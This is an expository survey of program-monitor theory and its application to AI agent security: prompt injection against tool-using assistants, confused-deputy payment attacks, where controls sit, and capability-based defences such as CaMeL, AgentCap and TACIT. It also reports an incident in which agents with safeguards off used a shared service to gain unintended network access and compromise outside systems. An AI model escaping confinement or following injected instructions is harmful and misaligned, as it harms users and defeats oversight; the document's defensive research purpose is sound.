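A monitor that can only stop a program cannot enforce the rule that every request is eventually answered. However long a request has waited, the program might still answer it at the next step, so no finite number of steps can prove a violation. Stopping the program would ensure that the answer never came. Schneider gives a similar example from commerce. A monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a payment from doing anything except deliver, but it cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can simply do nothing.

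Adding a deadline turns the rule into a safety property, because an unanswered request becomes a violation at a definite moment. If the deadline is a number of program steps, the monitor can stop the program before it passes, but stopping the program does not help if the deadline is in seconds, because the clock keeps running. Basin and colleagues (2012) refined Schneider's theory to allow for this by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe.

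A monitor also cannot enforce a rule that a program's messages must reveal nothing about a secret, but for a different reason. Whether the message "yes" reveals anything depends on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only what happened this time. The two-state automaton instead enforces a stricter rule that blocks every message after the program reads the secret, including harmless ones. A designer can often make a policy enforceable by forbidding more than necessary, as long as the program can still do useful work.

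The limit applies to monitors that learn about a program only by watching it run. A compiler or a theorem prover can examine the code beforehand and draw conclusions about all its possible executions, so Schneider's proof does not cover these tools.

### Monitors that hold actions back

Bauer, Ligatti and Walker's *More Enforceable Security Policies* (2002) describes monitors that can do more than stop a program. Their *edit automata* can suppress an action and let the program continue, or insert actions that the program did not perform.

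They illustrate this with a market where customers take apples and pay for them. When a customer takes three apples, the automaton holds back the action. If the customer pays for all three next, the automaton releases both actions together. If the customer does something else, the automaton issues a warning and cancels the transaction, so no apples leave without payment.

What an edit automaton can enforce depends on how enforcement is defined. The 2002 paper's strict definition requires the monitor to pass on a compliant program's actions one at a time, as the program performs them. Bauer and colleagues proved that, under this definition, edit automata can enforce only safety properties when a program may perform any actions in any order. The apple automaton does not meet the definition because it delays even an honest customer's apples until the customer pays.

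Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), dropped the requirement that a compliant program's actions pass through immediately. The monitor could delay them, as long as all of them still came out in the right order. This lets edit automata enforce some policies that are not safety properties, such as the rule that a program which does anything must eventually perform an audit. The automaton holds back every action until the program performs the audit, then releases them all. It cannot force the program to perform the audit, but if the program never does, none of its actions take effect.

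Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce a class of policies called *infinite renewal properties*, provided that doing nothing is acceptable and that a computer can check whether a given finite execution is acceptable. A policy belongs to this class if an endless execution is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are acceptable. The automaton can then hold back actions until the execution including them is acceptable, release them and repeat. The class includes all safety properties and also policies that require every transaction to be complete.

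It does not include every rule about what must eventually happen. Ligatti and colleagues consider the rule that a program must eventually close every resource it opens. An edit automaton can enforce this if there is only one resource, by holding back the opening until the program closes it. With two resources, a program could proceed as follows:

*open 1, open 2, close 1, open 1, close 2, open 2, close 1, open 1, ...*

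Every time the program opens one of the two resources, it later closes it, but after the first step at least one is always open. An automaton that held back the program's actions until both were closed would hold them back forever. If it released them sooner, it might let the program open a resource that it never closes. The same problem arises with the rule that every request is eventually answered, if a new request can arrive before the program has answered the last one.

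Holding actions back also works only if their effects can wait. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a monitor cannot pretend to send an email and let the program read the reply before deciding whether to send it, because nobody will reply to an unsent message. Some actions also have a different effect if they are delayed. Other actions cannot be inserted by a monitor at all. Bauer and colleagues mention a rule that two parties must exchange signed documents. If only one party signs, the monitor cannot supply the other's signature without that party's private key.

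### Is any mechanism neutral?

These limits support one objection to the Hydra slogan, that no mechanism is neutral between policies. A monitor that can only stop programs suits rules that forbid actions but cannot enforce rules that require them. A kernel with built-in ownership favours policies that put a file's creator in charge, which is why Hydra's designers left ownership out. But the capabilities they used favour policies that let people with access decide whom to share it with. On this view, whoever designs a mechanism also chooses some of the policy, and calling the result a mechanism hides that choice.

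The history of Flask offers some support for this. Flask grew out of an earlier system, DTOS, whose mechanisms did not depend on any particular policy. Spencer and colleagues report that these mechanisms still could not support some policies, especially those that change while the system is running.

Spencer and colleagues treat flexibility as a matter of degree. In a perfectly flexible system, the policy could allow, refuse or add to any operation, using the entire state of the machine. They think a real system can come close enough if the policy controls a defined set of operations and can use a defined part of the state. The more complete the set, and the more finely it divides the operations, the more flexible the system is.

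An engineer can therefore investigate the objection for a particular system by listing the operations that the policy does not control and the facts that cannot affect its decisions. In Flask, for example, every permission depends on exactly two labels. A request to change a program's priority also contains a number, which the policy cannot directly take into account. The designers could create one permission for raising a priority and another for lowering it, but not one for every possible value. Flask also limits the policy because the object managers determine which existing labels the security server considers when it labels a new object, although different policies might need different labels.

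The separation is still useful despite these residual policies. A company that runs Flask can change which roles may open which files by editing a database. If the rules were part of the file server, the company would have to rewrite the server. But finer control also makes policies harder to write. Flask's file server, for example, has 24 permissions for operations on directories alone.

Mechanisms also differ in whom they put in charge, and thinking in degrees does not answer that part of the objection. Hydra let the people who held capabilities decide whether to share them, whereas Flask leaves the final decision to whoever controls the security server. Spencer and colleagues consider this an advantage because they want access to follow a system-wide policy. A researcher who wanted to share a bibliography without asking an administrator might prefer Hydra, and counting the operations each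 system controls would not settle that disagreement.

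## Enforcement outside the model

Developers give most agents rules in plain language. A payment assistant's standing instructions might forbid it to pay anyone not on the user's list, and many software projects keep a file listing what coding agents must never delete. The model reads these rules in the same context as the user's request and the tools' output. Whether such rules are a protection mechanism in Hydra's sense depends on what happens when the model does not follow them.

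### Rules that only the model applies

The argument that they are not a mechanism has three premises.

1. A protection mechanism must hold even if the program it confines is hostile.
2. Text that an agent reads can steer its model, so a designer has to allow for a model that is pursuing an attacker's goal.
3. A rule in the context has an effect only if the model obeys it.

It follows that the rule gives no protection in the very situation that mechanisms exist for.

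Operating systems are normally designed on the premise that programs may be hostile, so the kernel must respond safely to any system call a process makes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies this standard to agents by treating the model as an untrusted component, whether a bad action results from an attack, a misaligned goal or a mistake. This does not assume that models usually misbehave. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, compare the model to the user of an operating system, the runtime to the kernel, and the tools to system calls. The kernel should protect other users' files even if one user falls for a phishing message.

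Li and colleagues graded common defences for agents against Anderson's criteria for a reference monitor. Rules in the prompt met none of them. The model may ignore a rule, so the check does not always happen. Injected text arrives in the same context and can override the rule, so the rule is not tamper-proof. The rule also cannot be verified, because no one can work out in advance what a neural network will do with it. Methods that train a model to separate instructions from data received partial credit because they are harder to bypass, but they failed on tampering and verification. Checks outside the model, such as sandboxes and code that intercepts tool calls, scored much better. Li and colleagues based these grades on argument and did not attack each defence.

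A prompt rule does well on one of the three questions drawn from Hydra, since a developer can rewrite it without changing the runtime. It does badly on the other two because the model has to interpret the rule to apply it, and if the model misinterprets it, the rule does nothing to limit the damage. Plain language may be a good way to state a policy, but something else has to enforce it.

### Low failure rates and guarantees

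One objection to enforcement outside the model is that developers now train models to resist injection, and that a model that almost never follows injected instructions is good enough. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, defences in the model can stop many attacks, while controls outside it take engineering effort and reduce speed and usefulness.

The usual reply is that a low failure rate differs in kind from a guarantee. A program that checks account numbers against a list rejects every unlisted account, however many an attacker tries. If instead each attack succeeds independently with probability *p*, the probability that at least one of *n* attacks succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is one in a thousand and an attacker tries a thousand times, this is about 63 percent. Real attempts are not independent, which may help the attacker, who can reuse any text that works. A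 measured failure rate is also an average over the attacks that testers chose, and an attacker looks for others.

That program might have a bug. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveyed 39 papers on the software that runs agents' actions and confirmed four publicly recorded vulnerabilities in it, two of them in Claude Code. Vendors had patched all four. At Pwn2Own Berlin 2026, a contest that pays for working attacks, contestants demonstrated vulnerabilities in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. The rules excluded attacks that changed a model's output without crossing a security boundary.

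Enforcement code can fail too, but its failures are easier to deal with. A flaw in a monitor is a mistake in a specific part of its code, which the vendor can correct for everyone who installs the update. If the monitor is small enough, engineers can even prove that it has no such flaws, as they have for the seL4 operating system kernel. When a model follows an injected instruction, there is no faulty line to correct. Retraining may stop that particular text from working but leave an unknown number of others that still do.

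The reply seems right that good training cannot turn a prompt rule into a mechanism, but this does not show that an agent with a mechanism is always safer than one without. A carelessly configured sandbox might well stop fewer attacks than a well-trained model would resist. The guarantee also holds only if the policy is right, the enforcing code works and every access passes through that code.

Another objection is that capable agents will break out of whatever confines them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses an incident in which OpenAI was running agents in internal training and evaluation with some of the model's own safeguards switched off. The agents used a shared service to get more network access than their designers had intended. They compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No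 outside attacker directed them.

The paper answers that the boundary was incomplete. The designers had restricted direct connections but not what the shared service would do on an agent's behalf, so the system lacked complete mediation. One could give much the same answer after almost any escape, so it is weak evidence that confinement will work next time. But it does identify what to repair, and it shows how much a boundary has to include, since the services inside it may be large, general-purpose programs that nobody could analyse completely.

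### A textbook checklist

Li and colleagues examined how much protection current agents have by taking 116 operating-system mechanisms, across 19 subsystems, from standard textbooks and looking for a counterpart to each in agent products. This approach let them record missing mechanisms that a list of known attacks on agents might not have revealed.

| Verdict | Meaning | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Isomorphic | carries over essentially intact | 11 |
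| Degraded | the function exists, but its protection depends on the model or on an incomplete check | 26 |
| Missing | no counterpart found | 65 |
| Mutated | present, but behaves differently, such as a log that the agent itself can rewrite | 14 |

Nine of the mechanisms are also labeled "novel" because they raise a problem that operating systems do not have. For example, a program that wastes processor time slows a machine down, but an agent that wastes tokens also runs up a bill.

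Li and colleagues reached most of their verdicts, those on 84 mechanisms, by reasoning from documentation and design about where enforcement takes place. For ten mechanisms they cite a published measurement, attack or product document, and they tested 25 themselves, including three of those ten. Their 13 experiments ran on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. Of the 25 verdicts tested, 16 held, seven became more precise and two changed. From the documentation, agents had appeared to lack stable identifiers for running tasks and any authentication of messages between agents. In the experiments, both existed but were unreliable, so these two verdicts changed from "missing" to "degraded".

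Each run took place in a fresh container without internet access. In some runs, a script replaced the model and issued the product's own tool calls, which showed what the runtime would block regardless of the model's decisions. In others, a real model, gpt-6.1-sol, chose the actions, with five runs per test. Even when all five runs agreed, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate extended down to 57 percent, so Li and colleagues report only that they saw no exception.

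Comparing the scripted runs with the real-model runs distinguishes enforcement from good behaviour. The scripted agent could reach an internal machine on the network under all three products. With the real model, Codex CLI's agent contacted the machine in five of five runs, Gemini CLI's in one and Claude Code's in none. Someone who saw only Claude Code's real-model runs might have concluded that a mechanism was protecting the machine. All three products used the same model, so Li and colleagues think the difference came from each product's prompts and tools.

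The same thing happened when another program changed a file while an agent was working on it. The agent preserved the change in all 99 valid runs with a real model, usually by reading the file again or adding to the end of it. Only one product had a writing tool that checked for such changes, so in the others, preserving them depended on the agent's own behavior.

A check outside the model may still fall short if it belongs to a single tool, as the access checks in these experiments did, because it does not cover other routes to the same resource. The check has to apply to the whole process or to the resource itself, and the agent must not be able to change it. In their most permissive mode, all three products let the agent write to its own settings file, although Li and colleagues did not test whether the products would then adopt the new settings.

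Li and colleagues estimate that if the 84 untested verdicts were wrong as often as the 25 they tested, half or more of the mechanisms on the list would still have no counterpart in agents. The estimate is rough because they chose the 25 partly for being hard to settle from documentation. The number of missing mechanisms also doesn't measure danger, since a missing debugger and a missing privilege boundary each count once, and the computer running the agent still has its own protections.

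Current agents have some protection mechanisms, but mostly outside the agent itself. Of the 11 that carry over intact, four are protections, including sandboxing and hooks that intercept tool calls, and all four act between the agent and the machine it runs on. Inside the agent, actions prompted by the user's request, a downloaded file or a stranger's email all run with the same authority.

### Attacks on four assistants

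Pirch and colleagues tested a different kind of agent. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on its user's computer and has access to files, messages and accounts. Anyone can extend it with add-ons called skills. IronClaw is a similar agent designed for security, and Nanobot is a deliberately small one. NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container with restricted access to files and the network.

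The team tried 16 attacks, each from a malicious skill or from another person who could message the agent. A monitor in the kernel recorded whether each attack had its intended effect, and the team counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three attempts. The table shows how many succeeded. Five combinations of attack and agent, four for IronClaw and one for Nanobot, did not apply because the agent lacked the relevant feature.

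| Protection under test | Attacks | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled interface to the machine | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Isolation between users, tools and skills | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Sandboxing | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Network filtering | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Protected logs | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 16 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

OpenClaw does not use a sandbox by default, and all five attacks that a sandbox should stop succeeded against it. Only two of 15 such attacks succeeded against the other three agents. None of the four agents isolates users, tools and skills from one another, and 16 of the 18 applicable attacks that exploit this succeeded. NemoClaw's container protected the computer well, but a container around the whole agent cannot keep one user's conversation private from another user of the same agent.

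These figures do not show how often such attacks succeed in ordinary use. The versions tested date from May 2026, and the main tests used an open-weight model, qwen3.5-122b-a10b, that mostly followed the attacker's instructions. When Pirch and colleagues repeated the attacks on IronClaw with Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5.5, most still worked, some only after rewording, and one failed with GPT-5.5. A compliant model is still appropriate for testing a mechanism that is supposed to hold even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

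### Which actions a control checks

A control can check only the actions that pass through the point where it is placed. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 paths by which a model's decision can lead to an effect, such as a function inside the runtime, a call to a remote tool server, or a task that one agent hands to another. It compares eight arrangements, from no control to enforcement in the kernel, by which paths each would check. The main positions compare as follows.

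| Position of the control | Paths always checked, out of 15 | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway in front of remote tool servers | 1 | contents of the request |
| Gateway in front of remote and local tool servers | 3 | contents of the request |
| The runtime's own permission check | 5 | tool name, arguments and session |
| Policy engine inside the runtime | 5 | argument values |
| Operating system kernel | 13 | type of operation, file path or network address, and history of the process |

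Some other paths are checked only in certain installations, and a firewall can block direct network connections without evaluating them. Five paths bypass every control above the kernel, so combining those controls does not cover them. Most of the products that Toyoda and colleagues classified are at the positions with narrow coverage.

A tool, also called guardscope, tests the analysis by replaying a fixed set of 15 actions on a working installation. No model takes part, so each run is the same. Before measurement begins, the control has to block a forbidden test action, because a control that has started may not yet be enforcing anything. Guardscope then compares the control's log with the record from an independent kernel sensor.

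In one arrangement, a gateway and the runtime's own permission check together made a decision on all seven tool calls in the set, but the other eight actions took effect without one. For the kernel position, the team used the enforcement system from *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which checked seven of those eight actions and none of the tool calls. The 13 paths in the table are thus an upper limit, since a kernel control checks only the operations to which its developers have attached it. On these figures, the two kinds of control together would have covered 14 of the 15 actions.

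The test actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the comparison rests on analysis. Toyoda and colleagues drew up the list of paths in discussion with two AI models and give no proof that it is complete. They also measured only coverage, and a control that checks an action may still make the wrong decision about it.

### At the tool call or at the operating system

The two positions differ in the information a monitor has as well as in the operations it can reach. When an agent reads a file, for example, a monitor at the tool call has access to the tool's name, the path and the conversation that led to the request. A monitor in the kernel can detect that a process is opening a file at that path, but it has no information linking the operation to a tool or a task.

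When the assistant pays the electricity bill, a small program at the tool call can compare the account number with the user's list. ToolFence, one of the systems in Zhou and Zhang's survey, goes further and checks where a sensitive value came from, so it could refuse an account number that came from an email. A monitor in the kernel can detect only a connection to the bank. It can stop the assistant from contacting any other server, but it can't distinguish a payment to the electricity company from a payment to the thief.

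*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the older problem of database attacks. A firewall that examines network packets cannot recognise a malicious database command, because the packets carrying it are ordinary. Similarly, a prompt injection inside a tool's reply breaks no rule about system calls. A virtual machine around the whole agent can confine everything inside, including programs that the agent starts, but it has even less information about why any of them is running.

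Conventional systems reduce the problem by having several layers. As *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out, an operating system controls which files a browser may write, and the browser controls which cookies go to which website. Each layer handles the decisions for which it has the relevant information. An agent turns a loose request almost directly into low-level operations, with no such layers in between.

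For some tasks, an intermediate level may be a good place to enforce permissions. Rashidi describes ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that checks the requests the browser sends to websites instead of the agent's clicks and keystrokes. Any action that changes an account on a website must become such a request, so checking requests covers many ways of operating the page and still reveals what the website will be asked to do.

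The permission systems of cloud companies occupy another middle position. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the systems from Amazon, Google and Microsoft can identify which agent is calling a service and limit the services it may call. But the agent's credential does not record which task justifies the call, and the service receives no record of what the human user delegated. For example, the system can determine that an assistant may make payments, but not whether the user's request covers a particular payment.

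### Carrying meaning into the kernel

Several designs try to combine the two positions. Zou and colleagues propose checking an agent's declared intention at the tool call, then tying the resulting permission to rules on system calls so that a program cannot do more than the approved call allows. ActPlane translates rules from a project's instruction files into checks that run in the Linux kernel.

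To find out how many rules this could cover, Zheng and colleagues collected the instruction files of 64 popular software projects. They counted 1,361 statements that required, forbade or set conditions on an agent's actions. About 17 percent concerned matters such as reasoning or style, which no operating system can observe. Checking another 38 percent would require reading the contents of files. The remaining 607 rules concerned commands, files or connections that a kernel can check, individually or in sequence.

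Even a rule about observable events may lack the information needed to enforce it. Of the rules a system could observe, including those about file contents, only 26.4 percent contained all the information needed to check them. "Run the tests before committing" does not identify the command that runs the tests, and "do not update dependencies without approval" depends on what the user has approved. In ActPlane, a model fills in such details when it writes the rules, and the kernel then applies them without a model.

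The checks resemble Schneider's security automata. A process that reads a file of secrets receives a label, and any program it starts inherits that label. A rule can forbid processes with the label to open network connections. Labels are bits that the kernel combines with a bitwise OR, so the kernel does not depend on what they mean, just as Hydra's kernel did not depend on what annotations meant. The enforcement code has about 1,800 lines, which is within the range Anderson hoped for, but it runs inside the Linux kernel, so anyone who relies on it must also trust that kernel.

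Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with three tool-level controls: a model that judged each call, a set of text patterns, and a system that tracked the flow of information between tools. The test used 38 rules and 190 action sequences, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77.2 percent of the violations, while the other three each detected between 34 and 40 percent. All four performed similarly when the violation was in the tool call itself, but the tool-level controls found almost nothing when the forbidden effect was not visible in the tool call. With 32 rules loaded, ActPlane added 1.9 percent to the running time of a typical agent workload.

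ActPlane also tells the agent which rule it broke. With this explanation, the agent complied in 97.7 percent of detected cases, compared with 31.4 percent after a bare refusal. The explanation restores some of the meaning that a kernel error lacks. But a refusal blocks an action even if the agent doesn't understand why. Of the enforcement clauses in the 607 translated rules, 66 percent only notify the agent and so leave compliance to the model, as a rule in a prompt does.

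Many of ActPlane's mistakes came from its rules rather than the code that enforced them. Some rules were too narrow and missed violations, while others were too broad and caught permitted actions. When Zheng and colleagues showed the translating model the missed violations and let it revise the rules once, detection rose to 94.7 percent with no change to the enforcement code. That figure is slightly inflated because the model had already seen the cases it was then tested on.

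## Capabilities as permissions for agents

Controls outside the model can block forbidden actions, but if an agent runs with all of its user's authority, those controls have to detect every possible misuse of that authority. In capability systems such as Hydra, by contrast, a program can use only the objects for which it has received capabilities.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

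*The Confused Deputy*, published by Norm Hardy in 1988, describes an accident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. The compiler updated a file in SYSX with statistics on which language features people used, and it wrote debugging output to any file the user named. To let it update the statistics file, Tymshare had given it a licence to write to every file in SYSX.

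The billing records were in SYSX too. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place to put debugging output. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write there, found its licence and allowed the write. The debugging output replaced the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could reject any file name in SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to put output there, and the directory did not yet exist when the programmer wrote that part of the code. It could reject the billing file by name, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

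According to Hardy, the underlying problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its own licence, and had no way to indicate which one it was using. This makes ambient authority dangerous. The operating system applied all the compiler's rights to any name it supplied, including a name chosen by someone without those rights. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two, and files were not the only things that needed protecting.

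With capabilities, the compiler would have started with a capability for the statistics file and received another from the user for the debugging output. A user who could not write to the billing file would have had no capability for it to pass on, and giving the compiler only the file's name would not have worked. The compiler would not have needed to check anything, because it would never have used its own right to open a file that the user named.

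### The assistant as deputy

The assistant that pays the electricity bill is in the same position as the compiler. It has its own right to make payments, and the thief's message supplies an account number for it to pay.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* traces a similar attack through two agents. A user asks one agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and an invoice contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance agent but doesn't pass on the restriction that the task was only to read. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The paper notes that the attacker's request arrives in a document, whereas Hardy's user gave the compiler an explicit command.

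That difference affects what a designer should check. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused deputy by comparing the agent's rights with those of the user who gave the command. In its example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent uses its own access to answer. Checking the employee's rights would prevent this, but a similar check would not protect the person paying the electricity bill, because that person is allowed to send money to the thief's account. Whoever wrote the message lacks that right, but the system does not treat the writer as a user.

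A capability system would give the assistant a right to pay the electricity company instead of a general right to make payments. The thief can write any account number in a message, but the assistant has no capability to pay that account. If the company has changed banks, someone else must issue a capability for the new account, so the decision no longer rests with the assistant, which reads messages from strangers.

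### Local names for a model that handles text

A capability must be unforgeable, but a language model reads and writes only text, which anyone can produce. Hydra's kernel dealt with a similar problem by keeping the capabilities itself and letting programs refer to them by slot number. An agent runtime can do the same. For the electricity bill, it might keep the following table.

| Name the model uses | What the runtime stores | Rights |
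|---|---|---|
| bill | one message in the mailbox | read |
| payee | the electricity company's bank account | pay once, up to 150 euros |
| receipt | one file, created by the payment tool | read, attach |
| alice | Alice's email address | send one message |

1. The runtime puts the names in the left-hand column into the model's context, with a short description of each.
2. The model writes a tool call, such as one to pay 92 euros to "payee".
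3. The runtime looks up "payee" in the table for this task and checks the right and the limit.
4. It supplies the account number itself, makes the payment and removes the used right from the table.

The payment tool accepts only names from the table, so if the thief's message contains an account number, the model cannot pass it to the tool. The thief could learn the names and write "payee" in a message, but that would not add a row or change what a row refers to.

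*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a runtime with a table of this kind. Each entry lists a capability's holder, its purpose, the kinds of data it covers, and the permitted operations and destinations. An agent gains nothing by copying another agent's identifier, because the runtime also checks that the requester is the holder.

The table does not ensure that the model picks the right row. If the assistant can also pay the landlord, an injected message could cause it to send the electricity money there. Hardy's compiler could not have mixed up its two capabilities like this, because a programmer would have specified in its code which one to use for statistics and which for debugging output. In an agent, the model makes that choice each time, possibly after reading text written by an attacker. Capabilities limit the damage from a bad choice to what is in the table,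 so the table should contain only what the task needs.

### Tools on a menu

Papers on agents use the word "capability" for several different things, some of them very different from Hardy's. In the weakest sense, it means that a tool is on the list the model can choose from. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let a developer limit the list of tools, but by default none checked the values in a call, such as an amount or an account number, against a policy before carrying it out.

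An agent given a menu of tools still has ambient authority over everything each tool can reach. In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain's normal code changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. A checking program with a list of approved accounts blocked the same call. An early version of that program, however, approved payments whose amount was the special value "not a number", because the comparison with the spending limit didn't catch it.

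### Labels on values: CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the word "capability" for labels attached to data. It assumes the user's request is genuine and treats whatever the tools return as possibly hostile. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL splits the work between two models. One plans the task without seeing untrusted text, and the other extracts information from that text, such as the amount on a bill, but has no tools. An interpreter runs the plan, makes the tool calls and stores the extracted information in variables. An instruction hidden in an email therefore cannot add a step to the plan.

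It can still corrupt a value. If the reading model picks out the thief's account number, the plan will pass that number to the payment tool. The interpreter therefore labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy function written in Python receives the arguments with their labels and allows or denies the call. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a case in which a reading model takes an address from an untrusted email. The address is still marked untrusted when it becomes the recipient of a new message, so a policy can block the message.

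The usual test for such designs is AgentDojo, a collection of simulated tasks in banking, office work, Slack and travel, with prompt injections planted in the tools' output. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces CaMeL's results for two models, each with 963 attack trials. No attack succeeded with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and one did with o4-mini-high. The share of tasks completed varied widely. In the travel setting, it was 1.4 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.3 percent with o4-mini-high.

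*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several agents. The instructions that one agent sends another must not depend on anything a tool returned, and other values travel separately with their labels. The tests used a policy that permitted everything, so they measured whether injections could change what the agents did, not whether the labels stopped bad values.

### Tokens for tool calls: AgentCap

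In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) use "capability" to mean a signed permit that a policy engine issues for an individual tool call. They assume that an attacker may control everything the model reads, and thereby the calls it proposes, but cannot forge signatures or bypass the tool interface.

1. The model proposes a call and declares a purpose, such as paying a bill.
2. The policy engine checks the request. Among other conditions, the policy must allow that purpose for that tool, the agent must already hold any permission the call depends on, and sensitive arguments must have an acceptable source.
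3. If every check passes, the engine issues a signed token for the action and resource. In the banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and works once.
4. A gateway checks the signature, the expiry time, the remaining uses, the identity of the agent and whether anyone has revoked the token. It then forwards the call.

The declared purpose provides little protection by itself, because the model supplies it. The check on sources provides more, because a policy can mark the recipient of a payment as sensitive, and the engine then refuses any recipient that appears only in untrusted text. This would stop the payment to the thief, but it could also stop a legitimate payment, since a user who asks an assistant to "pay this month's electricity bill" does not mention an account number. The policy's author would have to designate another trusted source, such as the user's saved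 payees.

AgentCap's token differs somewhat from the capabilities Hardy described. It covers transfers from a bank account but does not name the payee, so a separate check has to connect the right to the person who receives the money. The agent also holds no token in advance. It requests a decision at each call, much as Flask's file server requests one from the security server, and the token records that decision.

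Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao tested the design on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another collection of injection attacks. The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

| Test | Model | Attack success without AgentCap | Attack success with AgentCap | Fall in tasks completed when no attack was present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 points |
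| AgentDojo | GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent | GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 points |

Each figure comes from a single run. Some of the attacks that still worked on GPT-4o only tried to make it write a particular answer, which involves no tool call. In others, the policy did not mark an argument as sensitive or a source as untrusted. The team wrote the policies from the tool descriptions and the test tasks and froze them before the evaluation, so a company that cannot list its users' requests beforehand might well see a larger drop in completed tasks than the table shows.

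### Code that a compiler can reject

Odersky and colleagues use "capability" in a sense close to Hydra's. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes short programs in the language Scala instead of making separate tool calls. A capability is an ordinary value, such as an object that gives access to one folder or one server. Scala's type system records which capabilities each piece of code can use. If a program uses a capability it has not received, the compiler rejects the program before any of it runs. The agent's code may not use language features that would let it hide a capability from the compiler.

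This lets an agent work with secrets it cannot reveal. When the agent opens a file in a protected folder, it receives the contents in a wrapper. It can apply a function to them only if that function holds no capabilities, and the result stays wrapped. For example, a function can count the words in a secret contract, but it cannot save, print or send the text, because each of those actions requires a capability. For work that needs a language model, the agent can pass the wrapped text to a trusted model on the user's own machine and get a wrapped summary back. When the agent prints the summary, the user sees the text, but the agent's own model receives only asterisks.

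Odersky and colleagues treat the agent's main model as if it were working for the attacker. They trust the compiler, the library that provides the capabilities, the software that runs the code, and the local model. They do not cover leaks through timing or anything done by an outside program the agent is allowed to start.

The main experiment used a software project with a folder of passwords, keys and confidential documents. It paired each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 injections and added 11 requests in which the user tried to obtain the secrets, for a total of 131 trials per model. With the wrapper, neither Claude Sonnet 4.6 nor MiniMax M2.5 leaked anything. Without it, Sonnet leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax in 11. A correct compiler should prevent every leak, so the more informative finding is that the agents could still work. With the wrapper, Sonnet completed 99.2 percent of the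 ordinary tasks and MiniMax 90.0 percent, both higher than without it.

In *LACUNA*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) extend this idea to programs with gaps that a model fills with code while the program is running. The compiler checks the new code in the context of the gap, so the code can use only the tools and data available at that point. If any line fails the check, none of the new code runs. For example, if the code subtracts 50 from a balance and a later line has a type error, the balance does not change.

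The table below compares these systems with CaMeL on AgentDojo. The percentages are shares of user tasks completed, and the last column shows the number of successful attacks out of roughly 950 per row.

| Model | System | Banking | Workspace | Slack | Travel | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | CaMeL | 52.8% | 53.8% | 48.6% | 1.4% | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | TACIT | 56.9% | 50.5% | 40.0% | 64.3% | 0 |
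| Gemini 2.5 Pro | LACUNA | 63.2% | 56.3% | 42.9% | 63.6% | 7 |
| o4-mini-high | CaMeL | 62.5% | 81.4% | 68.6% | 74.3% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | TACIT | 59.0% | 52.9% | 47.6% | 68.6% | 1 |
| o4-mini-high | LACUNA | 66.0% | 55.5% | 49.5% | 71.4% | 1 |

The attack that counted against TACIT did so on a technicality. The agent booked the right hotel, but the test checked for the name of the attacker's hotel, which appeared in reviews the agent quoted. LACUNA's failures matter more. They are another case of the landlord problem, with the compiler in place of the table. Zhao and colleagues explain that the compiler does not stop an attacker who persuades the model to misuse a capability that its task legitimately requires.

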